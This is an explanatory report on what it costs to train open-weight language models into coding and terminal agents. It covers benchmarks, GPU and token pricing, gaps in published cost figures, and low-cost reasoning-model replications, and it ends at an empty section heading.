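# What it costs to turn an open-weight model into a capable agent

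## What has to be paid for

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so that anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. Models published this way are called open-weight models, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), users can modify them "in unrestricted ways".

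An open-weight model can be turned into an agent, a model that pursues a task over many steps, calling tools such as a command line or a search engine and reacting to what they return. University groups, startups, hobbyists and large companies have all done this, and their costs have differed enormously. Downloading the model is usually free. They pay for tasks for the model to attempt, computers to run them on, examples for it to imitate, and processor time for training. In this report, "base model" means the open-weight model they start from, however much training it has already had.

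### What a scaffold adds without training

A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it needs a scaffold (some engineers call it a "harness"), a program that gives it tools, runs its actions and returns the results. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a very plain scaffold, Terminus 2, which gives the model only a single terminal session. At each step the model receives the current contents of the screen and replies in a fixed format with an analysis, a plan, the commands to run and a note on whether the task is complete. Terminus 2 sends the commands to the terminal, and the loop repeats. Other scaffolds add special tools for viewing and editing files.

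A better scaffold can greatly raise a model's score without changing its parameters. In an extreme example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 solved 2.7% of a set of real software bugs with an early scaffold built on text retrieval and 28.3% with the best one. The gaps between good scaffolds are smaller. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites a rise from 62.3% to 70.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on a 2026 Terminal-Bench leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% with OpenAI's own scaffold and 78.2% with Terminus 2.

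None of this helps much if the model cannot use the tools. Pi and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on a benchmark of command-line tasks using the Terminus 2 scaffold, and it solved 3.4% of them. After they trained it on recorded terminal sessions, it solved 27.4% with the same scaffold, level with an open coding model fifteen times its size.

The cost of training a model to act as an agent matters to proposals that would restrict AI to tools, allowing models that answer questions but not models that act by themselves over many steps. A developer could comply by releasing a model that is not an agent, but if the weights are open, someone else can add the missing training. The restriction then holds only to the extent that this training is too expensive or too conspicuous. A determined individual could afford a few thousand dollars, but if the training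 cost tens of millions, a regulator would have only a few companies to watch.

### One task, from issue to tested patch

Most of the vocabulary of agent training is easiest to learn from an example. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported a small bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django checks new usernames against a pattern that should admit only letters, digits and a few symbols. The pattern ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break, so usernames ending in a line break got through. Grosse suggested ending the pattern in `\Z` instead, and Django's developers did so.

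That report is now a task in a benchmark. The agent receives the text of the issue and starts in a container, an isolated computer in software, which holds Django's code as it stood before the repair. In a typical attempt, the agent searches the code for the username check, opens the file, writes a short script that reproduces the bug, changes the pattern in the two places where it occurs, and runs the script again. It then submits a patch, which is a list of the lines to delete and the lines to add. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and the record of the model's reasoning, its actions and the tools' output is called a trajectory.

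A test that the agent has not seen then checks the patch. Django's test file, in the copy published as Debian's *test_validators.py*, passes a username with a final line break to both versions of the check and requires an error each time. The test fails with the old pattern and passes with the new one. The file also contains ordinary names such as "jean-marc" that the check must accept, so an agent cannot pass by rejecting everything. The task, container and test together make up an environment.

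In training, the test result becomes a reward. NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model runs commands and reads their output for up to 100 turns. A fresh copy of the container then runs the tests, and a correct patch earns a reward of 1.

A rollout also has to fit into the model's context, the amount of text the model can process at one time, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). The issue the agent is asked to fix, every file it opens, every error message and all of the model's own reasoning take up room. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), a study of cheap training for coding agents, reports that such rollouts often need 32,000 tokens or more. In two of the data sets examined in the paper, roughly a quarter of the rollouts ran past 32,768.

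### How the benchmarks score an agent

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that contains the Django bug, consists of 500 issues from twelve Python projects on GitHub, nearly half of them from Django. An agent's score is the share of issues it resolves. To resolve one, its repair must make failing hidden tests pass without breaking others that already passed. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 with the makers of SWE-bench, an earlier and rougher benchmark. It had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the SWE-bench tasks, with three developers reviewing each, and dropped those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. Brand and Denain report that the screeners thought an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the remaining tasks and less than an hour for about 90%.

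The benchmark has become less reliable for measuring the best models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. In 59.4% of them, reviewers found faults in the tests or the description serious enough to make the task extremely hard or impossible. Those roughly 82 tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, more than the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated. OpenAI also found that leading models had been exposed to some of the answers. Given only the task number of the username bug, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the exact fix. By June 2026 the best reported score was 95.0%, according to Digital Applied (2026), which is hard to explain with that many faulty tasks unless models are recalling answers.

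Researchers who train open-weight models still use SWE-bench Verified, largely because they can compare their results with many earlier ones. The gain over the base model is probably better evidence than the score itself, since the training data for both versions may include the same GitHub pages.

Terminal-Bench is a series of benchmarks of work done on a computer's command line, such as compiling programs, configuring servers, training small models and analysing data. Each task consists of an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution that shows the task is possible. The tasks have changed between versions, so a score on one version cannot be used in place of a score on another. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 of them in version 2.1, and most scores rose. Version 3.0 brought in harder tasks. In the results that Terminal-Bench published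 with it, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% on version 2.1 and 21.1% on version 3.0. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks and gave agents a flat limit of eight hours.

Most results on either benchmark are pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt. Snorkel AI (2026), a company that runs several benchmarks, also lists pass@3, which counts a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds, and pass^3, which requires all three. If an agent has an even chance on every task and its attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 50%, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, and its pass^3 is 0.5³ = 12.5%. Some scaffolds make several attempts and submit the one that looks best, which raises the score but uses more computing. Brand and Denain prefer pass@1 because it is closest to what a user of a coding agent gets.

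Context length can distort a comparison just as badly. Shen and colleagues tested several models on SWE-bench Verified at more than one length and set the results beside scores that others had reported (marked with an asterisk):

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA-32B | 49.5% | 54.2% | | |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 50.0% | 59.1% | | 68.0%* |
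| GLM-4.5-Air | 50.5% | 57.4% | | |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.3% | 39.7% | 59.2%* | |

A model with a short context can run out of room before it finishes a repair, so the same model can complete more tasks with a longer one. The first three models gain five to nine points between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens without further training. GLM-4.7-Flash appears to gain 22 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, but some of that may come from differences in scaffold or settings, because Shen and colleagues did not measure the higher score themselves. Comparing models at different context lengths can reverse their ranking. SERA-32B at 64,000 tokens beats Devstral-Small-2 at 32,000 by four points, but loses by five when both have 64,000.

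Doubling the context length often nearly doubles the memory the user needs each time the model runs. Some scaffolds delete old tool results during a run to save room, so stated context lengths may not be comparable.

### The steps of a conversion and their bills

The first step is to choose a base model. The download may be free, but the choice determines much of the later cost, because every later step involves running or training the model. Shen and colleagues' agent, with 32 billion parameters, needs at least one graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory to run. GLM-4.5-Air, with 110 billion, needs eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs to run at full context, or fewer with some compromises. A poor match between model and method also wastes money. Training on the same published data produced a score of 32.6% on SWE-bench Verified with one generation of Qwen model and about 25% with the next.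 Some base models need little work to become capable agents. GLM 5.3, an open model, scores 32.4% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 in a table from Snorkel AI, close to the 34.1% scored by the closed model Claude Fable 5.

The next expense is tasks and environments. GitHub has plenty of bugs to use as tasks, but each one needs a container with the right old versions of the right software, and a test that distinguishes good repairs from bad ones. Most of the money goes to engineers' time, and the rest goes to storage and, increasingly, to using other language models to write tasks automatically. Pi and colleagues kept this cost down by preparing one container image for each subject area, such as data science or security, instead of one for each task, as earlier projects had done.

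Once the tasks are ready, the developer can collect trajectories. Usually a teacher model, stronger than the base model, attempts the tasks, and the developer keeps the records worth imitating. The developer pays for tokens if the teacher is a commercial model, or for GPU time if it is an open-weight model running on rented processors. Shen and colleagues put the cost of one trajectory made by the SWE-smith method with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about $0.52, including writing the task, so 5,000 of them would cost about $2,600.

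Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model to imitate the trajectories. The usual unit of cost is the GPU-hour, one graphics processor in use for one hour. To compare runs on different hardware, researchers instead count FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplications. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. LoRA, a cheaper method, leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones, which takes much less memory. Longer trajectories cost more to train on, so many developers cut them short.

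A model trained by imitation rarely gets much better than its teacher. Reinforcement learning (RL) can take it further. The model attempts tasks itself, and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. A model that almost always fails has hardly anything to learn from, which is a good reason to fine-tune first. RL also means paying for several kinds of work at once, because some GPUs generate rollouts, others update the parameters, and CPUs run the containers. In NVIDIA's early experiments, each training step used 16 tasks with 32 rollouts apiece, so 512 containers ran at the same time on about 512 CPU cores. A step took around 20 minutes, compared with seven for NVIDIA's other kinds of RL task, so expensive hardware was in use for longer.

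The last expense is evaluation, which is easy to overlook in a budget. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) puts GPT-5.5 at $0.76 per test. The benchmark's standard leaderboard command makes five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, which would cost about $340. Newer versions use far more tokens, and Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion on its leaderboard run for version 4.0. Developers also have to repeat their tests because scores vary. Shen and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs of the same experiment, and they estimate that confirming a one-point improvement takes about 15 runs.

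The final-run cost of an agent is the cost of the training run that produced the released model, excluding earlier trials. The project cost adds the data, environments, failed runs, evaluation and staff. One team's headline price of $2,000, for 40 GPU-days, covers the data and training for one model but none of the team's 234 evaluation runs.

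## How to work out what a run cost, and what published figures leave out

The cost of a single run, whether it collects trajectories, trains a model or tests one, is a short sum:

run cost = (GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour) + (interface tokens × price per token) + sandbox time + grading

API tokens are the tokens a developer buys to use another company's model. Sandbox time is the cost of renting the containers the agent works in. Grading is the cost of deciding whether an attempt succeeded, by running tests or using a second model as a judge. The project cost covers many such runs, including failed runs and evaluations, plus the salaries of the people who plan them. Most published figures cover the final training run and some of the data.

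GPU-hours include idle time. Eight GPUs reserved for 4.4 hours make 35.2 GPU-hours, even if they are idle for half that time while tests run in containers.

Token counts are easier to get wrong. A scaffold usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the bill grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Suppose that each of 50 steps adds 600 tokens. The finished trajectory is 30,000 tokens long, but the model has read 600 + 1,200 + … + 30,000 = 765,000 tokens. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) prices GPT-5-mini at $0.40 per million input tokens, so this input would cost about 31 cents. Counting only the finished trajectory would give just over one cent. Many providers discount text that the model has already read. Zhao and colleagues' figure doesn't assume this discount, and it matters whether other published figures do.

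### GPU prices in late 2026

Papers often price an hour on an H100, the NVIDIA processor most common in this work, at about $2. SERA's $2,000 for 40 GPU-days comes to $2.08 per GPU-hour. Even in 2025, that was low for on-demand rental, which customers can end whenever they like. In the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the middle half of on-demand H100 prices ran from $2.00 to $3.00 in September 2025 and from $2.20 to $3.00 in December. Customers who committed for a year paid around $1.70 in October 2025, so $2 was a reasonable estimate for them.

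Then demand rose. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year H100 contract reached $2.35 per GPU-hour by March 2026, almost 40% above its low, and on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU. For some months a small team might not have been able to rent a machine at any listed price.

By October 2026 H100s were available to rent again, at prices that depended heavily on the seller. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts an index of actual deals with specialist GPU clouds at $2.74 and the median of 36 advertised prices at $3.53. The big general-purpose clouds charge more. Amazon's prepaid blocks cost $47.757 an hour for a machine with eight H100s, or $5.97 per GPU, according to the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September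 2026* (2026), written for a marketplace that itself rents out GPUs, found that most on-demand prices were between $2 and $7 and the highest was about $12.29.

The B200, a newer and faster NVIDIA processor, cost far more by then. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a price of $9.52 per hour on 28 November. SemiAnalysis reported $3.68 in April, but the two outlets measure prices differently, which may account for some of the apparent rise.

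For a run of 10,000 GPU-hours, the choice of price matters a great deal:

| Processor and price | Per GPU-hour | 10,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| H100, usual assumption in papers | $2.00 | $20,000 |
| H100, index of actual deals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $27,400 |
| H100, median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $35,300 |
| H100, Amazon prepaid block, October 2026 | $5.97 | $59,700 |
| H100, dearest on-demand machines, 2026 | $12.29 | $122,900 |
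| B200, SemiAnalysis index, April 2026 | $3.68 | $36,800 |
| B200, EconoTimes, 28 November 2026 | $9.52 | $95,200 |

Multiplying a $2 estimate by about 1.4 brings it up to date for a team that can get the typical deal, and multiplying by about 1.8 does so for one that pays the typical advertised price. The B200 rows need another adjustment, because a B200 can do roughly 2.3 times as much arithmetic per hour as an H100. The same arithmetic costs about as much on a B200 at $9.52 an hour as on an H100 at $4.20. Renting B200s at that price makes sense mainly for a team that needs their larger memory or is in a hurry.

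GPU rents and token prices also need separate updates. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that H100 rents rose during 2026 while token prices fell. A project that bought its trajectories from a commercial model may therefore have become cheaper to repeat, while one that generated them on rented GPUs became more expensive.

Universities often own their GPUs, and their papers may report GPU-hours without a dollar cost. The market rent is still a reasonable price for those hours, since somebody else could have used the machines.

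### Services that charge by the token

A developer can also train a model without renting GPUs, by using a hosted training service that keeps open-weight models on its own machines and charges for the tokens it processes. Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, is one of the best known. The developer's program runs on an ordinary computer, where it chooses the examples and scores the model's attempts. It sends instructions to Tinker, which does the heavy computing and updates a set of LoRA parameters. Tinker has separate rates for text the model reads, text it writes and text it trains on, and these rates depend on the base model.

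A reader can judge whether such a charge is high by estimating the computation it covers. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. LoRA skips part of the last step and can save up to a third of the total. A model with 32 billion parameters needs about 6 × 32 billion × 1 million = 1.92 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for every million tokens. An H100 can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If a training program reaches 40% of that peak, which takes some skill, a million tokens take eight minutes and cost 37 cents at $2.74 per hour. If it reaches only 15%, they cost 98 cents.

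At an illustrative price of $1 per million training tokens for a model of this size, a hosted service would charge $450 for three passes over 5,000 trajectories of 30,000 tokens each, or 450 million tokens in total. An experienced team could do the same work on rented H100s for about $170. A beginner would pay about as much to train on rented GPUs as to use the service, plus rent for the time the GPUs sat idle during debugging. So hosted training probably reduces the skill required more than it reduces the price.

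Reinforcement learning on a hosted training service costs more than the training rate suggests, because the developer pays for every token of every rollout, including failed ones. The containers the agent runs in usually cost extra. A paper about a model trained on such a service may not report GPU-hours, in which case the number of tokens is the figure to look for.

### A sum that does not come out

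AgentHER (Ding, 2026) is a method for reusing failed trajectories, which most developers throw away. An agent asked to find a supplier below a certain price may fail but still compare seven suppliers correctly. One language model summarises what the agent achieved and writes a new request that the trajectory satisfies, and a second model checks that the request and trajectory match. Ding applied this to 3,000 failed attempts at web tasks and kept 2,144 of them. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, solved 17.8% of a separate set of tasks after training on successful trajectories alone, and 26.5% when the relabelled failures were added.

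Ding breaks the costs down more carefully than most authors. Detecting the type of failure cost $0.39, summarising the results $0.55, writing new requests $0.84 and checking them $1.20. These add up to the stated $2.98, and dividing by the 2,144 usable examples gives the stated 0.14 cents each.

The table lists the training cost as $4.20, but the calculation given in a note, 4.4 hours × 8 GPUs × $1.05 per hour, comes to $36.96. The total for relabelling and training should then be $39.94 instead of $7.18. This also changes one of the paper's conclusions, that relabelling makes up about 42% of the spending. With the corrected total, it makes up about 7%.

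If $1.05 were the price of the whole eight-GPU machine, the result would be $4.62, which doesn't match either. Another line in the same table also counts against that reading. The checking model ran for about ten minutes on eight A100s, an older type of NVIDIA processor, at a cost of $1.20. If it had the machine to itself, that is around 89 cents per GPU-hour, compared with 12 cents for the training line.

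The reported training time may be wrong, rather than the reported cost. Ding trained the model for three passes over about 2,600 examples of at most 4,096 tokens each, or at most 33 million tokens in total. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, one A100 running at 40% of its peak would finish in about three hours, and further training on pairs of examples might add two more. Four hours on one A100 at $1.05 an hour cost exactly $4.20. An efficient set-up might therefore do the job for around $5, but the set-up as described, with eight GPUs for 4.4 hours, would cost about $37.

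Both totals leave out the cost of collecting the trajectories. Ding collected 3,000 failures and 500 successes with GPT-3.5-turbo, and describes fresh rollouts as "orders of magnitude more expensive per pair" than relabelling. At only a hundred times the cost of relabelling, 3,500 rollouts would come to about $490, more than ten times the corrected total. A team that already has failed trajectories can fairly count them as free. The cost table also covers only the 7B model, although Ding fine-tuned larger ones too, including GPT-4o through OpenAI's hosted service. He gives no cost for those, for repeating each training run three times, or for the three annotators with doctoral training in the field who checked samples of the data.

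### One run and the whole project

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to give an idea of how much larger a project is than its final run. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on series of text games such as Hangman and number guessing. The games in each series share a hidden pattern, and a model that notices it can do better in later games. In number guessing, the pattern might be that the answer is always one of the same three numbers. Each training run used four A100 GPUs.

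| Experiments | Training runs | A100-hours | Average per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on one game | 10 | 1,630 | 163 |
| Training on four games together | 2 | 330 | 165 |
| Leaving out one game to test on | 4 | 270 | 68 |
| Varying the prompt and feedback | 12 | 2,300 | 192 |
| Evaluation | – | 330 | – |
| Sum | 28 | 4,860 | – |

Training took about 4,530 A100-hours in total, nearly 28 times the average of 163 hours for a single-game run. Including evaluation, the total is about 30 times that average. At Ding's assumed price of $1.05 per A100-hour, a single-game run costs about $170 and everything in the table costs about $5,100. The average combines models that played ten games in a row with an equal number that played one at a time, so the longer runs probably cost more than $170.

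Someone who only wanted the resulting model would not need to spend the full $5,100, because most of the 28 runs were meant to answer scientific questions, such as whether richer feedback during training helps. The strongest model in the four shared games came from a single run of roughly 165 A100-hours, one of two that trained on all four games together.

The table doesn't cover the whole project. Mittal and colleagues tuned their training settings on number guessing before the main experiments, but their compute statement has no entry for that work. They present results for six games but list single-game training for only five, leaving out Wordle. The two Wordle runs would add about 330 hours if they took the average time. They also tested three commercial models, with 120 attempts per model at each game, but don't give the cost of the tokens.

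Zhao and colleagues are more open about what they exclude. Their method, StepLearn, has the agent collect written advice as it works and doesn't change the model's parameters. For comparison, they trained an open-weight Qwen model on a benchmark of web tasks and another of simulated household tasks. Supervised fine-tuning took 42 GPU-hours and cost $84, while TTRL, a method in which the model learns from its own attempts, took 92 GPU-hours and cost $184. Both figures use a price of $2 per hour for an H20 GPU. The paper states that these costs exclude discarded development runs and the final evaluation. It doesn't give the number of discarded runs, so readers can't work out what the whole project cost.

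Other gaps in these figures appear only in the description of the training. For the web tasks, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on 9,415 examples that they adapted from an earlier project at no cost. For the household tasks, TTRL started from the model they had already fine-tuned. Its listed cost is $108, but repeating it from the original Qwen model would cost $132.40, because it would also require the $24.40 fine-tuning run.

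Their main cost table also lists two different kinds of cost side by side. StepLearn's $31.10 on the web tasks covers running an agent through 155 tasks five times each, while the $59.60 for supervised fine-tuning covers training a model but not running it on any of those tasks. Training is paid for once, whereas StepLearn's cost grows with every task, so which is cheaper to use depends on how many tasks the agent will eventually do.

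### Staff time and dead ends

Published costs almost never include work on ideas that failed. Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, has written an unusually frank account of the failed ideas that preceded SERA. He switched to coding agents in August 2024, and SERA came out in 2026, at least sixteen months later. He published nothing for about a year in between.

Dettmers began by studying how a model with 8 billion parameters failed on SWE-bench, where it solved almost nothing. The model kept misspelling the names of functions it was trying to look up. When he had the scaffold search for the closest real name, the score rose to 7%. Repairing unfinished tool calls raised it to 14%, and further changes raised it to 24%. Then a new generation of Qwen models could make most tool calls correctly, so the scaffold no longer held open models back and the team had to turn to training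 data.

By then health problems had forced Dettmers to stop working for a time, and an intern, Ethan Shen, was doing most of the work under his guidance. They first tried to teach searching and editing separately. With 500 examples, small models became almost as good at searching as the leading models. Editing needed many more examples, and generating them cost as much as generating complete repairs. Training on complete repairs worked nearly as well and was much simpler, so they stopped teaching the two skills separately.

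For their second approach, Dettmers's team planted bugs in working code and recorded a stronger model repairing them. Another group published the same idea around that time, using tests to confirm that each bug broke something. Dettmers's team had too few people to build the infrastructure for those tests, so they checked only whether a repair overlapped with the expected one. That shortcut eventually led to SERA. They already had a publishable result from the search work but held out for a better one.

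The team had 32 GPUs for most of this work and 96 towards the end. Thirty-two GPUs can provide SERA's 40 GPU-days in 30 hours. Over a month, they provide about 23,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $46,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, 23 times the headline price of $2,000. Dettmers doesn't say how heavily the GPUs were used, so the real figure could be lower.

Staff probably cost more than the GPUs for much of that period. If a researcher costs a modest $10,000 a month including overheads, the headline price of $2,000 covers about six days of their work, and a full year costs sixty times as much. Five researchers had contributed by the end. One of them built the software that lets users run the model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which makes the agent easier to use but doesn't raise its benchmark score.

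A later developer doesn't have to pay for all this again. Dettmers's team released its code, so someone else can start with the method that worked and pay something close to the headline price, plus a few evaluations and the time it takes to get the software running. When a tested recipe is public, the final-run cost is therefore the better guide to who can afford a conversion. But it understates what a team will pay to build an agent that nobody has built before, because that team has to find the recipe first.

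### How to spot a missing cost

Few authors list their exclusions as Zhao and colleagues do, but most omissions leave traces elsewhere in a paper:

| Missing cost | Signs of it | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the GPU-hours | The price doesn't match the number of GPUs and the running time, or the authors use the price of a whole machine as the price of one GPU | Multiply GPUs by clock hours by price, and check the result against a count of FLOP |
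| Trajectories | The authors call their data "existing" or "public", or the budget begins after collection | Multiply the number of attempts, including failures, by the tokens read and written in each |
| Earlier training | The run starts from a model that the same team had already trained | Add the cost of the earlier run |
| Sandboxes | Many containers run at once, but the paper reports only GPU time | Multiply the number of rollouts by their average length and the rent for a container |
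| Grading | A language model judges the attempts, and the bill covers only the agent's tokens | Count one judgement per attempt, or more if several models vote |
| Failed runs | The cost applies to the "final" or "retained" run, or the authors tuned settings without reporting the trials | Ask the authors for their total GPU-hours, since a paper rarely contains enough to work this out |
| Repeats and comparisons | The scores are averages over several training runs, but the price is for one | Multiply by the number of repeats, and add the alternative versions that appear in the results |
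| Evaluation | The results cover many models and benchmarks, but the budget stops when training ends | Multiply models by tasks by attempts by the cost of an attempt |
| Staff | The project produced new software or hand-checked data, and the budget lists only computing | Multiply the months of work by the number of people and a typical salary with overheads |

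## Low-cost copies of reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before answering. OpenAI popularized the approach with o1 in 2024 but did not release the model's weights or training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters that roughly matched o1. That winter university groups also released much smaller copies, some trained for less than the price of a laptop. Those prices set expectations of what it costs to retrain a model, but they are a poor guide to the cost of an agent because the copies answer each question in a single response, without tools.

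### Copies for $9 to $7,800

One of the first low-cost copies was Sky-T1, from the NovaSky group at the University of California, Berkeley. According to NovaSky's *Sky-T1*, the group had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model, solve problems in maths, coding and science. They threw away the wrong answers, had GPT-4o-mini tidy up the rest, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the resulting 17,000 examples. The advertised cost of $450 covers 152 H100-hours at about $2.96 each. It excludes the cost of running QwQ and GPT-4o-mini and of earlier trials, in which models with 7 and 14 billion parameters improved only slightly.

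Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Announces Sky-T1-32B Open Source AI Model* (2025) reported that Sky-T1 "outshines competitors like OpenAI's o1", but NovaSky had compared it with o1-preview, an earlier and weaker version of o1. Even o1-preview scored 75.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, while Sky-T1 scored 56.8%.

*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also from Berkeley, cost even less, at under $30. It used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to play Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to check its own attempts and try alternatives. The training gave it skill at only this one game, though Mindplex's *TinyZero emulates DeepSeek for $30 on a specific task* (2025) concluded that the project "shows how you can make advanced models cheaply".

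The shortest training run was in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples in 26 minutes on 16 H100s. That is about seven GPU-hours, or $14 at $2 an hour. Choosing the examples took far more work. Google's Gemini wrote answers to 59,029 questions, two Qwen models attempted most of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the attempts so that the researchers could discard easy questions. They then picked long answers from 50 subject areas. Training on 1,000 random examples gave a much worse model, and training on all 59,000 was hardly better than training on the chosen 1,000. Part of s1's score comes from a technique that needs no training. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the program adds the word "Wait" and makes it continue.

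DeepScaleR and Tina both started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who built DeepScaleR, estimated that copying R1's reinforcement learning directly would take at least 70,000 A100-hours even at that size. They needed only 3,800 because they started from that model and raised the limit on answer length in stages, up to 24,000 tokens. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) built Tina by training only LoRA parameters on 7,000 problems, using two L40S GPUs that rent for about $1 an hour each.

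Tina's advertised cost of $9 covers training up to the best saved version of the model and testing that version once. To find the best version, Wang and colleagues had to test the others too, which brings the cost to $31. All the experiments in the paper cost $526. Because the team chose the best version using the same benchmarks it reports, the reported scores are probably a little too high.

By the end of 2025, Sina Weibo, the Chinese social media company, had gone much further with a model of the same size. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes VibeThinker-1.5B, which the company built from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The developers first fine-tuned the model. For each of several branches of maths, they picked the version that most often found a correct answer when given several tries, rather than the one with the best single answers. They averaged the parameters of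 these versions, then used reinforcement learning, concentrating on problems that the model solved about half the time. The training cost $7,800.

Xu and colleagues also list DeepSeek's cost for R1 as 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. That covers R1's post-training, which turned an existing language model into a reasoning model, but not the far larger job of creating the language model.

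| Model | Base model | Training | Hardware | Stated cost | AIME 2024, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | RL on Countdown | 2 GPUs | under $30 | – |
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on 17,000 examples | 8 H100s for 19 hours | $450 | 16.7% → 43.3% |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on 1,000 examples | 16 H100s for 26 minutes | about $14 (at $2 an hour) | 26.7% → 56.7% |
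| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL on 40,000 problems | 3,800 A100-hours | $4,500 | 28.8% → 43.1% |
| Tina | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL with LoRA on 7,000 problems | 2 L40S GPUs | $9 | 23.3% → 43.3% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SFT, then RL | 3,900 H800-hours | $7,800 | 6.7% → 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek's own, 671 billion | SFT and RL | 147,000 H800-hours | $294,000 | 79.8% (after) |

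A difference of a few points between two models in the last column is weak evidence of which is better. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and the 2024 edition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. NovaSky and the s1 team tested the same Qwen model before training it and got scores ten points apart, a difference of three problems. When Wang and colleagues retested DeepScaleR, it scored 36.7% instead of 43.1%. VibeThinker's gain of more than 70 points is much larger than these discrepancies.

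VibeThinker-1.5B narrowly beat R1 on this test at about one thirty-eighth of the cost. It doesn't replace R1, though, because it scored 46.7% on GPQA Diamond, where R1 scored 71.5%. R1 also came first, so DeepSeek had to pay to work out a method that later teams could read about.

### Why the runs were cheap

In each attempt in these projects, the model reads a question, reasons and answers in one uninterrupted piece of text, so the GPUs never have to wait for a program to run in a container. Long attempts are still expensive, which is why Luo and colleagues saved so much by keeping answers short at first. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to train the Olmo 3 models, identifies the number and length of the attempts as what makes reinforcement learning expensive. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, with a maximum of 32,768.

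Marking the answers cost almost nothing, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a program can instantly compare it with the official one. Luo and colleagues removed problems that would have needed a language model to mark them, partly because this would have slowed training.

Four of the six copies were also very small. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a 1.5-billion-parameter model needs about 9 billion FLOP per token, one twenty-first of what a 32-billion-parameter model needs. The smaller model also fits on cheaper GPUs.

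The tests were also narrow. Competition maths depends more on careful working than on broad knowledge, where small models are weakest. When NovaSky added programming examples to the maths examples used to train Sky-T1, the model's AIME score fell from 43.3% to 36.7%, and the team had to add harder problems in both subjects to restore the score.

Finally, the copies relied on expensive earlier work. Tina's $9 paid only for the last step. Before that, Alibaba had trained the original Qwen model, DeepSeek had spent $294,000 on R1's post-training, and R1 had produced some 800,000 examples for DeepSeek's smaller models to imitate. Sky-T1 and s1 likewise learned from examples produced by QwQ and Gemini, respectively. The prices are still accurate, since anyone can download the same starting models, but they hold only while good starting models are free.

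### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

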